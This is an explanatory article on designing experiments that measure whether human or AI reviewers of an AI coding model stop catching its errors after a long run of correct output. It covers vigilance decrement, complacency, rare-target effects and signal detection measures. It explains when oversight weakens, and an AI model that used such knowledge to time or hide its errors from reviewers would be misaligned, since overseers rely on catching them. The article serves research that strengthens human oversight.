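# How to test oversight of an AI model that fails after a long reliable stretch

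## What the test measures, and the terms it needs

Human oversight of an AI model means that people watch the model's output and step in when something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as perhaps the final safeguard against the risks such systems pose. Oversight could weaken if people who have seen a model get things right for weeks stop checking it carefully. To test for that, an experimenter gives people a long run of correct output, lets the model go wrong, and records whether and when they notice.

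Suppose a software company has an AI model write changes to its code, and each reviewer checks 40 changes a day for ten days. One of each reviewer's 400 changes is wrong. The test measures how the chance of catching that error depends on how many correct changes the reviewer saw first. That number is perhaps a dozen if the error comes on the first morning, and more than 380 if it comes on the last afternoon. Plotting the share of reviewers who catch the error (the hit rate) against the number of correct changes before it gives a decay curve. The curve might be flat, drop within a day and then level off, or hold steady for a week before falling. Each reviewer either catches the error or misses it, so plotting the curve requires many reviewers who meet the error at different points.

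### Why ordinary tests miss it

The usual way to test a model is to run it on tasks with known answers and measure the percentage it gets right. In the example, that is 99.75%, but this figure doesn't measure how well reviewers catch the model's errors. Suppose two companies each use this model for 100,000 changes, about 250 of them wrong. If reviewers catch 90% of the errors at one company and 10% at the other, about 25 errors get through at the first and 225 at the second, even though the model is equally accurate at both.

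Other studies do include human overseers, but usually in one short session where much of what they see is wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people with at least basic Python complete six programming tasks each with a coding agent. The agent's first attempt was correct in only two of the six tasks. In two others it contained a silent failure, an error that no alarm, failed check or warning reveals. The code passed the available checks but broke a less obvious requirement or went wrong on an unusual input. In the last two it contained a visible failure, an error that a failed check or other signal reveals to the overseer. In those tasks the checks failed and a comment exposed the problem.

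In the first half of the session, participants fixed the silent failure in 10 of 36 tasks. The experimenters then showed them how their solutions had done, and in the second half they fixed 18 of 35. Practice may explain part of that rise, but someone who has just learned that the agent's code fails is in a very different position from a reviewer who has approved 300 good changes in a row. Even after seeing their results, participants missed about half the silent failures. Across the whole session, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of 43 misses. A short test can therefore establish that people overlook plausible errors, but it can't estimate how much worse they become after a long record of success, because no participant has experienced one.

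The same work does contain hints that success matters. One person told the interviewers, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." In the experiment, participants caught 12 of 24 silent failures that came straight after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. But those 11 results came from six people, so the size of the gap is very uncertain.

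### The overseer and the failure

An overseer is the person, or in some set-ups a second AI model, whose job is to catch the tested model's errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three things that effective oversight can involve: taking over when the system fails, detecting its errors, and judging well enough when to rely on it that person and system together outperform either alone. This test measures error detection. It records whether the overseer flags the wrong output, but not whether the organisation then acts on the flag.

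The reliable stretch is the period before the failure when the model's output is always or nearly always correct. A late failure is an error that comes after the reliable stretch. It can be a single wrong output, as in the code example, or a lasting drop in accuracy, as when an update makes a model worse at one kind of task and nobody announces it.

A first failure is the first error that an overseer meets from a given system. A late failure is often also a first failure, but not always. For example, a reviewer who spotted a trivial slip on day two has already had a first failure when a serious one occurs on day nine. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a paper on the brain's responses to automation errors, describes a "first failure effect", in which the first failure someone experiences strongly anchors how they deal with the system afterwards. An experimenter can therefore test each overseer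 on a first failure only once, so this kind of study needs many participants.

### Three ways for checking to get worse

Psychologists were studying declining watchfulness long before people checked AI output, and they have found at least three separate phenomena that could make the decay curve fall.

The oldest term is the vigilance decrement, the decline in people's detection of rare signals the longer they monitor for them. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces its laboratory study to 1948, when Norman Mackworth had people watch for occasional irregular jumps of a clock hand. Their detection reliably declined after the first half hour. A telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive did nothing. This suggests that a code reviewer would miss more late in a long sitting and recover much of their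 vigilance by the next morning.

Automation complacency means directing too little attention to checking a reliable system, and so missing its failures or catching them late. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2017) summarises the classic demonstration, a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues. Participants in a flight simulation had to handle tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring. When they monitored the engines by hand, they detected over 70% of the problems. When automation took over the monitoring and they had only to catch its failures while doing the other two tasks, detection fell substantially. Detection did not fall this way when they had no other tasks. So complacency seems to require other demands on a person's attention, and most people who review AI output at work have many such demands.

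The phrase "less than one should" is hard to apply. Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) point out in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* that inferring complacency from a missed error is close to circular, and that some researchers prefer to compare how often a person checks with an "optimal" rate. Someone then has to work out that rate, and checking a very reliable system less often can be rational.

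The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage-screening task raised the miss rate fourfold. The effect does not require fatigue or trust in a machine. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found the effect in both novices and professionals. Most of the low-prevalence conditions in their sample had targets in 2% to 5% of trials. The reviewers in the code example meet an error in 0.25% of changes, well below the range that laboratories have studied most.

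A reviewer who misses the faulty change on the tenth afternoon could be tired, busy with other work, or used to seeing good code, and we can't tell which from the miss alone.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is different from reliance, though people often describe this whole problem as too much trust. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, define trust as an attitude that involves a willingness to be vulnerable to what an automated system does, and reliance as the resulting behaviour. In a self-driving car, reliance means leaving the automation switched on and watching the road less. Several studies found that drivers who trusted the system more also monitored it less, but others found no such relation.

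A questionnaire measures how much a code reviewer trusts the model. Reliance shows in how many minutes the reviewer spends on each change, whether they run the code, and how many changes they let through unread. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants were almost as confident when they missed a silent failure as when they fixed it, although the time they spent differed nearly twofold (5.8 minutes against 10.8). A test of oversight should therefore record what people do and use their ratings as a supplement.

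Even for behaviour, a test needs more than one measure. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* covers Anthropic's analysis of how people use its coding agent. Experienced users moved towards approving the agent's actions automatically, which looks like growing reliance, but they also interrupted it more often when something seemed unusual. A researcher who logged only automatic approvals would conclude that these users had stopped overseeing the agent, when they may have moved from checking every step to watching for trouble.

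### Sensitivity and criterion

The test needs two scores: the hit rate, which is the share of erroneous outputs that the overseer flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of correct outputs that the overseer flags. The hit rate is easy to misread on its own, because an overseer who flags every output has a hit rate of 100% but is useless.

Signal detection theory combines the two. It supposes that each output gives the overseer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Correct outputs usually give little and wrong ones usually give more, but the two spreads overlap, so some good code looks fishy and some bad code looks fine. The overseer flags whatever exceeds a threshold. Two quantities then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages of the two spreads, in units of their width, and it expresses how well the overseer can tell wrong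 output from right. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages, and it expresses how much evidence the overseer needs before flagging. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed this framework for people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI output. The formulas are:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

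c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. A positive c means the overseer is conservative, or reluctant to flag. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies both formulas to language models that must decide whether to act, so they work just as well when the overseer is a model. The formulas assume the two spreads are equal. The measure d_a, used later with the airport data, does not.

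Suppose that early in the ten days reviewers flag 80% of wrong changes and 10% of correct ones. The z values are 0.84 and −1.28, so d′ is 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12 and c is −½(0.84 − 1.28) = 0.22. Late in the ten days they flag 60% of wrong changes and 3% of correct ones, which gives z values of 0.25 and −1.88. Sensitivity (d′) is now 2.13, almost unchanged, while the criterion (c) has risen to about 0.8. The reviewers can still tell wrong changes from correct ones about as well as before, but they have become less willing to flag a change.

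The same fall in hits can come about in other ways, and only the false alarms give the difference away:

| Reviewers | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the ten days | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Late, less willing to flag | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 0.81 |
| Late, less able to tell | 60% | 24% | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| Late, a quarter of changes approved unread | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 0.59 |

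In the last row, reviewers read three out of four changes as well as before and approve the rest unread. They appear to have become somewhat less sensitive and somewhat more cautious about flagging problems, though neither has happened. Klein and Feltmate warn that spells without any response are hard to distinguish from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity. Reviewers of AI-written code can easily be tempted to approve changes unread, so d′ and c need to be checked against records of what reviewers opened and for how long.

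The distinction between criterion and sensitivity affects the choice of remedy. Instructions, rewards and expectations about how common errors are can shift a criterion, while lost sensitivity more likely calls for rest, training or better tools. There is strong evidence that the prevalence effect is a shift in criterion. Caruso and colleagues found a large shift towards caution when targets were rare (a standardised difference of 1.80) and no reliable change in sensitivity, though small studies with extreme results probably inflate the 1.80 figure. Researchers have disagreed about the vigilance decrement since 1963, when one pair attributed the decline to a stricter criterion and another pair to a loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis found sensitivity losses in the great majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered.

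Critics answer that many of those losses could be artefacts, and *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) explains why. If observers almost never raise false alarms to begin with, their false alarm rate can barely fall. A stricter criterion then lowers only the hit rate, and the formulas give a lower value for sensitivity even if sensitivity hasn't changed. Careful code reviewers may well start with a false alarm rate that low.

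The code example also has a problem with hit rates. Each reviewer sees 399 correct changes but only one wrong one, so an individual hit rate can only be 0% or 100%, and z is infinite at both. A common correction replaces 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of wrong changes each reviewer sees. When N is 1, both become 50%, which erases the difference between reviewers who caught the error and those who missed it. Hit rates therefore have to come from groups of reviewers, or from more errors per reviewer.

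Designing such a test involves a series of choices, each of which limits the next. The first is the time scale, because tiredness, the rarity of failures and growing trust affect overseers to different degrees over an hour, ten days or six months. The time scale limits how the designer can set up the reliable stretch, including how long it lasts, how close to perfect the model is, and what overseers learn about their own results. The designer then chooses the failure, which must be hard enough to need real checking and fair enough that an attentive overseer could catch it. Each person can experience a first failure only once, so the designer must also decide whether to plant further known errors, called seeded errors. These help track the decline in one person's oversight, but they may keep that person more alert than real work would. The analysis must suit the resulting mix of single failures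 and seeded errors. Finally, the designer must interpret the results, which includes deciding whether overseers who checked less were neglecting their job or using their time sensibly.

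## Choosing whether to test tiredness, rarity or growing trust

Tiredness sets in over minutes or hours and eases with rest. People adjust to the rarity of errors over tens to hundreds of items, however long those take to arrive. Trust in a particular model probably grows over days to months. All three differ between the first morning and the last afternoon of the ten-day example, so a designer who wants to explain a fall in detection has to vary one and hold the other two as steady as possible.

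The choice of which cause to test depends on what the company could do about it and how much of the reviewers' time the test needs. Shorter sittings help tired reviewers, but not well-rested reviewers who have stopped expecting errors. A study of tiredness needs only an afternoon, while a study of growing trust needs weeks of each reviewer's time.

### Tiredness and the clock test

*Workload Transition* describes radar observers on long wartime flights over the Bay of Biscay, who missed more of the blips that marked German submarines as their watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked Mackworth to study the problem, which led to his clock experiments. According to Shalev in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, the practical aim was to find the best length for a shift.

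In the 1948 test, a six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face, one step each second. It skipped a step 12 times in 20 minutes, or on 1% of its movements, and participants had to report each skip. Some people watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break. Detection fell at the half-hour mark and stayed low, but the break restored it fully.

Two more groups had a second task during a two-hour watch. One waited for instructions by telephone and received a single message, after an hour, telling them to try harder. Waiting for the call made their detection worse overall, but it rose sharply when the message arrived. The other group also watched a display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour. The experimenters had told them to be on high alert and expect more signals at that point, yet their detection didn't improve.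 The telephone call interrupted the watch as well as urging more effort, and the failure of the danger-zone warning suggests that the interruption caused most of the improvement.

The size of the decline varies between laboratories. Klein and Feltmate reproduce three curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour. In one, detection fell from about 85% to 75%. In the other two, it started around 70% and ended just above 50%, after 80 minutes in one and 120 in the other.

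### What the theories predict

*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) compares three explanations for the decline. Two of them, resource theory and underload theory, try to explain the usual pattern in watch-keeping tasks, where hits fall, false alarms rise and responses slow down, which suggests a loss of sensitivity. According to resource theory, attention draws on a limited supply that runs down with use, so detection should fall fastest when the work is hard or hurried. Underload theory holds that monotony lets attention drift, so the fall should be worst when little is happening.

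Rubinstein proposed dynamic-allocation resource theory in 2020 for inspection work, where people must give a verdict on every item. In this theory, people actively change how they respond to save effort. They demand more evidence before they flag something and settle sooner on "nothing wrong". Hits, false alarms and response times should then all fall, while sensitivity stays the same.

Observers may also report fewer signals as a session goes on because they start out expecting too many and adjust as they learn the true rate. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1978 analysis of 30 experiments in which Craig found strong support for this idea. If Craig was right, some of the decline that researchers blamed on time was adjustment to rarity, which makes it hard to study tiredness alone. A designer can reduce this problem by giving people a long practice period at the true error rate before measurement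 starts.

Task speed also matters. In 1979 Parasuraman reviewed the existing experiments and found sensitivity losses only in tasks where items came quickly, at intervals of about 2.5 seconds or less, and people had to compare each one with a standard held in memory. The 1995 meta-analysis found losses in a wider range of tasks, though speed still made a large difference in some of them. Code reviewers do compare each change with a remembered standard, but 40 changes in an eight-hour day is one every 12 minutes. The speeds aren't directly comparable, since a single change can contain hundreds of lines that each need a look, but the classic experiments are still a poor guide to how fast a code reviewer will tire.

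Researchers also disagree about how much of the decline comes from lapses, when people aren't attending at all. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* compared the first and last blocks of a visual task in 99 young adults and found evidence for a stricter criterion, lost sensitivity and lapses. Klein and Feltmate report that Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a large existing data set in 2022 and found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

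Careful observers raise few false alarms, which makes their sensitivity hard to measure. In 2016 Thomson and colleagues found a way round this. Participants watched a stream of words for four-legged animals, and for one group the stream also contained a few lures, which were animals without four legs. When the researchers counted only responses to targets and lures, the criterion still became stricter over time, but the loss of sensitivity disappeared. Klein and Feltmate think Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older literature, so this doesn't settle the general dispute, but the method is still useful. In code review, a lure would be a correct change that looks wrong, such as an unusual but valid way of handling a missing value.

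### What happened to professional screeners

Airport X-ray screening is more like code review than the clock test is, because screeners search a cluttered image and judge each bag. European rules normally limit them to 20 minutes at a time, after which they must spend at least ten minutes away from the images. Buser suspects that this limit came from watch-keeping experiments, and reports two studies of screeners working longer.

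In the first study (Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2020), 71 professional screeners inspected images of cabin bags for an hour in each of two sessions, three to five weeks apart. Half the bags contained a gun, knife or bomb in one session, and one in eight did in the other. One group took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening, and the other worked without breaks.

Sensitivity rose slightly between the first and second 20 minutes, perhaps because the screeners were warming up, and showed no decline over the hour. The criterion also moved. Screeners became more willing to reject a bag when half the bags held a threat, and less willing when one in eight did. Both shifts happened between the first and second 20 minutes and then stopped. Breaks had no detectable effect on performance. Tiredness should have moved the criterion the same way in both sessions, so the screeners seem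 to have been learning how often threats appeared, even though the experimenters had told them the rate beforehand.

The result depends partly on how one measures sensitivity. Buser and colleagues estimated the ratio of the two spreads of evidence (harmless bags to bags with threats) at 0.65, so they used d_a instead of d′:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(hit rate) − s × z(false-alarm rate)]

Here s is the ratio of the spreads, and when s is 1 the formula gives d′. The choice of s can change the conclusion. For the code reviewers who became less willing to flag, d′ stays at about 2.1, but d_a with s at 0.65 falls from 1.99 to 1.75, so they appear to have lost some sensitivity. The right s for code review could be quite different from the one for baggage, so a designer should estimate it from pilot data.

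CASRA's *Science & Security* (2018), a newsletter from the Zurich research centre that ran the experiment, gives several reasons for caution. The screeners knew it was a test and all came from one airport, and performing well for one hour doesn't prove that people can do so several times a day for months. Those who worked without breaks also reported more stress, though the levels were low (1.7 on a five-point scale, against 1.4 with breaks). Even the rarer threats appeared in one bag out of eight, far more often than real screeners encounter bombs.

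Buser's second study dealt with some of these problems by following screeners at work for four months. One group could screen for up to 60 minutes and stop whenever they felt tired, while a control group kept to 20 minutes. Threat image projection (TIP) software supplied the known targets by inserting fictional threats into images of real bags. The analysis of the longer sessions covered 1,170 sessions and about 250,000 images, over 6,000 of which contained a planted threat.

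Time on task had no clear overall effect on hits. They fell as a session went on only when workload was high, meaning that the screener was getting through many images per minute. At every level of workload, screeners sent fewer bags for a manual search and decided faster as time passed. (The thesis prints the key statistical coefficient with a positive sign, which would normally put the fall under low workload. Since the text describes a fall under high workload throughout, the sign is probably a misprint.)

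An earlier field study also found that workload matters. In 2016 Meuter and Lacherez analysed planted threats from sessions of up to 30 minutes at an international airport. The detection rate fell by 2 percentage points, but only in sessions where screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute. According to CASRA, the decline began after ten minutes and then grew steeper. Meuter and Lacherez had no false-alarm data, so they could not tell whether the screeners had become worse at distinguishing threats from harmless items or more reluctant to flag them.

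These results go against underload theory, which predicts the worst decline when there is least to do. Resource theory correctly predicts the effect of workload, but it doesn't explain why screeners sped up and rejected fewer bags. Dynamic-allocation theory explains both the workload effect and the change in screeners' behavior. The field evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because some rejected bags really did contain something prohibited, so the share of bags rejected isn't quite a false-alarm rate. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, so the longest sessions came disproportionately from people who still felt fresh, which may have hidden a larger decline. The average session lasted about 35 minutes, and screeners said it became hard to continue at around 39.

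The pattern is similar over longer periods. Buser describes a 2007 laboratory study by Ghylin and colleagues in which screeners worked for four hours. Hits and false alarms were lower in the fourth hour than in the first, and screeners responded faster, with no measured loss of sensitivity.

A designer who wants to test tiredness in code reviewers should therefore vary the pace of work as well as the length of the sitting, because performance may not decline at a leisurely pace. When reviewers are hurried, the first sign of tiredness would probably be quick approvals, so the test should record how long they spend on each change.

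### Rarity

The fourfold rise in misses mentioned earlier comes from the best-known experiment on rare targets, which Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner published in 2005. Untrained observers searched for objects against a noisy background. They missed 7% of the targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

Ishibashi, Kita and Wolfe (2011), in *The effects of local prevalence and explicit expectations on search termination times*, repeated the comparison with simulated luggage and recorded how long people searched. Fifteen novices did 300 trials at each of three rates. They missed 2% of targets when 94% of bags had one, 6% when half did, and 15% when 6% did. The time they took to judge a bag without a target, whether correctly or wrongly, fell from 2.7 seconds at the highest rate to 1.5 and then 1.2 seconds. Their d′ was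 3.6 at both the highest and the lowest rate, while the criterion moved from −0.3 to 0.6. When targets were rare rather than common, people gave up sooner and needed more evidence to report one, but they could tell bags with a target from bags without one equally well. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes the same pattern of fewer hits, fewer false alarms and shorter searches.

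Some of these misses may be slips. A person who has pressed "no" 200 times in a row can press it again before fully taking in the display. Critics of the 2005 result showed that observers often catch such mistakes if they can correct their last response. A code-review test could let reviewers withdraw an approval within a minute or so, and count withdrawn approvals separately.

The effect may be much larger for extremely rare targets. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports data from a mobile game in which players look for 78 kinds of illegal item in X-rayed bags. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players had less practice at recognising the rarest items, which may explain part of the gap, but the comparison still matters for the code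 example, where one change in 400 (0.25%) is wrong. The data also suggest that people track how often each kind of target appears. A reviewer who finds a misnamed variable every day might still miss a security flaw, because such flaws almost never come up.

### How quickly people adjust

Telling people how common errors are has little effect on what they miss. In 2010, Lau and Huang used a coloured background to indicate whether a target was likely (50%) or unlikely (10%). In some blocks the colours were misleading, and the true rate stayed constant. Misses followed the true rate, although the colours did change how long people searched. In their second experiment, Ishibashi and colleagues found that accurate advance information changed search times modestly, but not enough to explain the whole effect of rarity. They concluded that people build up an estimate from a fairly long history, which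 instructions can change but not replace.

Wolfe and Van Wert estimated the length of that history in 2010. They gradually lowered the share of displays with a target from 100% to zero over 500 trials, then raised it again over the next 500. Observers' errors and criterion lagged behind the change by an amount that suggested people average over "about four dozen trials". Ishibashi and colleagues looked for faster adjustment over the last 5, 7, 10 or 20 trials of their luggage task and found no reliable effect. In a simpler letter search with more data, they found a small effect of the last few trials, which fits the idea that each trial slightly shifts people's estimate of how common targets are.

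If the same figure held for code review, reviewers would adjust to the rarity of errors early on the second day. Rarity alone would then produce a decay curve that drops over roughly the first 50 changes and then stays flat. A further drop between day three and day ten would need another explanation, such as growing trust.

This prediction is useful, but the figure behind it is less reliable at very low error rates. At an error rate of 0.25%, 89% of runs of 48 changes contain no error, and at 1%, 62% contain none. Someone who remembered only the last 48 changes would have trouble telling these rates apart, yet in the game data, people seem to respond very differently to targets on either side of 1%. They may keep a longer record for rare events, or a separate one for each kind of error. A designer should therefore place test errors at several points between the 20th and the 150th change to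 find where the curve levels off, rather than assume it does so at 50.

### When the overseer is a language model

A company might instead have a second AI model review the code, but the evidence so far doesn't show whether that model would also miss more errors after a long run of correct changes. In *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, Mao (2026) had three small open-weight models call a simple tool repeatedly, and made the tool fail at rates from one call in five to one in 10,000. The models met faults in a tool they were using, whereas an overseer reviews another model's work. Mao measured the length of the models' explanations and their stated confidence, which are weak evidence of how many failures they would have caught.

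When a model had to explain each failure immediately, its explanations averaged 28 words at a failure rate of one in 20 and levelled off at 17 to 19 words at the three rarest rates. But across 210 individual failures, Mao could not distinguish this curve from a flat line. The closest measure to a hit rate was a keyword search for any mention of a failure, which found one in almost 90% of explanations at the two most common rates, 42% at one in 1,000, and 75% at the two rarest. The search was crude, and these results are too uneven to show a steady effect of rarity.

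The long records of success were also mostly artificial. In runs of 50 calls, failures at the three rarest rates never happened by chance, so Mao arranged for one to occur in each run. Each arranged failure followed a note describing up to 10,000 earlier successes and a block of ready-made successful calls, so the models had read about a long reliable stretch without going through one.

An AI reviewer's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use, so earlier reviews can affect it only if they appear in its context, the text it receives with the current request. If the company's software opens a fresh context for every code change, the 300th review starts from the same point as the first, and the decay curve is flat apart from chance and differences between the changes. Mao makes a similar point that, without memory across separate sessions, expectations start afresh before each failure.

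Earlier reviews can still affect a model reviewer's verdicts if it handles many changes in one long context, keeps notes between sessions, or receives further training on its past verdicts. To test the effect of a long context, an experimenter can show the reviewer the same faulty change after 0, 50 or 300 correct ones. Long contexts can cause mistakes for other reasons, so the comparison needs a control of equal length in which some of the earlier changes were wrong and are recorded as wrong. A big advantage over testing people is that the experimenter can clear the context and present a first failure to the same model as many times as necessary.

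### Growing trust in a reliable system

Growing trust takes the longest to study and is the most relevant to a model that fails after weeks of good work. Reviewers may check less because they have come to rely on the model, and experiments on reliable automation give reason to expect this. The change could take days or months, and its time scale is much less certain than those for tiredness and rarity.

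Buser's field study is partly comparable because it lasted four months. Over that period, screeners caught a larger share of the planted threats, rejected more bags and took longer over each image. Evidently, months of repetitive inspection don't always make people careless. But the screeners were inspecting bags packed by strangers rather than the work of a reliable system, and planted threats kept appearing, with immediate feedback on whether they had caught them. Seasonal changes in luggage and familiarity with the planted images may also have contributed to the results. We therefore can't infer from the study how people would behave over four months with a model that is almost always right.

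Trust and rarity are difficult to separate, since reviewers come to trust a model because its errors are rare. But trust is tied to a source. Suppose that after eight days the company actually replaces the model with an equally accurate one and tells only half the reviewers. If the informed reviewers start checking more carefully, they had probably been checking less because they trusted the old model. If they had instead adjusted to errors being rare, an announcement should do less to change their checking, given what Lau and Huang found about instructions.

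Another approach uses two models at once. One group of reviewers gets 20 changes a day from model A, all correct, and 20 from model B, four of them wrong. A second group gets 40 correct changes a day, 20 from each model. On the fourth day, both groups get an error from model A. If the first group catches it more often, the overall error rate affects checking even when the model being checked had a perfect record until then. If the groups do equally well, reviewers are probably judging each model separately. That could be because they trust A or because they have learned how rare A's errors are, and in that case the two explanations make almost the same predictions.

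### Separating the causes in practice

In the ten-day example, the designer can isolate the effect of tiredness by placing the error at the 5th change on day six for some reviewers and at the 35th for others. Both groups will have seen a similar number of correct changes (204 and 234), but the early group will be fresh and the late group will have nearly finished the day's work. As a second check, the designer can give some of the late group a half-hour break just before the error, because rest should make them less tired without changing what they expect from the model.

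To study growing trust, the error should be the fifth change on day three, six or ten, with different reviewers for each day. All the reviewers are then rested when they reach the error, and they have seen 84, 204 or 364 correct changes. If a pilot shows that reviewers have adjusted to how rare errors are by about the 80th change, a further fall in the detection rate across these groups points to trust. If they take longer to adjust, the first test day has to move later.

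Testing rarity requires groups of reviewers who see errors at different rates over the same number of changes and days. Reviewers who see more errors will also trust the model less, which is why the two-model arrangement is worth the extra work.

The signatures below can help check whether a design has isolated the right cause. Experiments on the clock test, X-ray screening and visual search support the signatures for tiredness and rarity, but those for growing trust are expectations.

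| Cause | Time scale | Hits | False alarms | Speed | Design that isolates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiredness | Minutes to hours in one sitting | Fall, especially at a fast pace; recover after rest | Rise in many watch-keeping tasks; fall in X-ray inspection | Slower in watch-keeping; faster in inspection | Place the error early or late in a sitting on the same day, with and without a break |
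| Rarity of errors | Tens to hundreds of items | Fall, then level off | Fall | Faster decisions that nothing is wrong | Vary the error rate over equal numbers of items and days, with errors from a second model |
| Growing trust in one model | Days to months | Fall further after adjustment to rarity is complete | Fall if reviewers approve more changes unread | Less time per change and more unread approvals | Place the error early in the day after different numbers of days; change the model and tell half the reviewers |

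## Building the reliable stretch

Suppose 12 of 40 reviewers catch an error on the tenth day. Nine days of good code may have made the other 28 careless, or the error may be so hard to spot that only 12 would have caught it on the first day. To tell which, the designer needs a second group that sees the same error on the first day.

Robert Molloy and Raja Parasuraman made this kind of comparison in 1996, in an experiment where the automation failed once during a 30-minute session, early for some people and late for others. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), a paper on how drivers supervise automated cars, cites the experiment as evidence that people respond very poorly to the first failure of automation that has worked perfectly. But half an hour of monitoring also tires people, so a late miss could come from tiredness rather than from the automation's good record, and a longer test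 can hold tiredness constant.

### A schedule with three groups

In the running example, the company randomly divides 120 reviewers into three groups of 40. Every reviewer meets the same wrong change, but it comes as the 20th, 180th or 380th item. At 40 changes a day, it is always the 20th item of the day, on day one, five or ten. All three groups have therefore done about the same amount of work that day when they reach it, but they have seen 19, 179 or 379 correct changes. (Whether 40 people per group is enough is a matter for the analysis.)

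The other 399 changes can be the same for everyone. Of the three positions where the wrong change can appear, two correct changes fill the other two, so only the order of these three changes differs between groups. The wrong change has to make sense at all three positions, so it should touch code that no other change alters during the test.

If everyone starts on a Monday, the early group meets the error on a Monday and the other two meet it on a Friday. The designer can avoid this by staggering the start dates so that all 120 reviewers meet the error on the same date:

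| Group | Starts on working day | Correct changes seen before the error | Reviewer's own day when the error comes | Working day of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 19 | 1 | 10 |
| Middle | 6 | 179 | 5 | 10 |
| Late | 1 | 379 | 10 | 10 |

This also prevents a release deadline or a widely reported software failure from affecting one group's result and not the others'.

Even with this schedule, reviewers know the code better by day ten, which should help them find errors and could hide a decline in checking. Adding a fourth group would help. Its members would get four wrong changes every day and see the test error as their 380th item, so they would know the code as well as the late group but would have seen a much less reliable model. The comparison still wouldn't be perfect, because they would also have had more practice at finding errors.

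The early group must also be new to the model. Ebinger and colleagues compared early and late failures in a simulated car, which swerved into the next lane either two or ten minutes, approximately, into a 15-minute drive. Drivers' trust fell by 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, which is not a reliable difference. However, the researchers compared losses of trust, not how many drivers noticed the failure. All 40 drivers had completed two earlier drives with the automation, so even the "early" failure came after half an hour of experience. To keep the drives separate, the researchers told participants that each one used a different version of the system. In code review, practice items should come from human programmers or from a model with another name, so that reviewers have no opinion of the tested model before the first day.

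### Length in changes and in days

Driving researchers have tested reliable stretches that last more than a week. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* (Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), people took the same 25-minute simulated commute five times over 9 to 13 days. The car steered and controlled its speed while the driver watched the road. About 19 minutes into the last drive, the car approached a construction barrier in its lane, 50 metres beyond a 10 km/h speed limit sign. It kept to its normal speed of 30 km/h and didn't warn the driver, who had almost six seconds between the sign and the barrier.

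In the first study, the automation had handled everything correctly until then. Of the 22 drivers, 19 intervened only after passing the sign, and eight of those came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. Two drivers hit the barrier. In the second study, 23 other people took the same drives, but five times in each drive the car announced that it had reached its limits and gave them four seconds to take over. At the barrier, 15 of them intervened only after the sign, four came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and one crashed. As a group, the drivers in the second study reacted faster than those in the first.

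Neither study had a group that met the barrier on the first drive, so the results can't show that five drives made people slower. People on their first drive might have reacted just as late. The comparison between the studies is also limited, because the first ran in spring 2024 and the second that autumn, and nobody assigned drivers to them at random. In the first, 64% of drivers had taken part in simulator research before, against 35% in the second. The second group also trusted the system less before its first full drive, after only an introduction and a two-minute trial. These initial differences may explain some of the difference at the barrier.

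The measurements from earlier drives are more informative about change over time. In the first study, drivers reported more trust before the fourth and fifth drives than before the first. They looked away from the road about 20% of the time throughout, but each glance away seemed to get longer up to the fourth drive (Nkusi and colleagues didn't test that trend statistically). The car sounded an alert if a driver looked away for more than five seconds at once, or ten seconds in any 30, which may have kept the overall figure steady. Similarly, if a code-review tool makes reviewers open every file before they approve a change, the number of files they open will stay constant even if they stop reading them.

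Trust tended to rise during drives and fall slightly in the days between them. So 380 changes in two days may not build the same trust as 380 in ten, and the three-group schedule can't separate the effect of more changes from the effect of more days because both increase together. An extra group could review 20 changes a day instead of 40. The 180th change would then come on day nine instead of day five, still as the 20th item of the day. If this group caught the error less often than the middle group, the number of days would seem to matter as well as the number of changes. Both groups would need similar work for the rest of each day, since a lighter day could also change how carefully people review.

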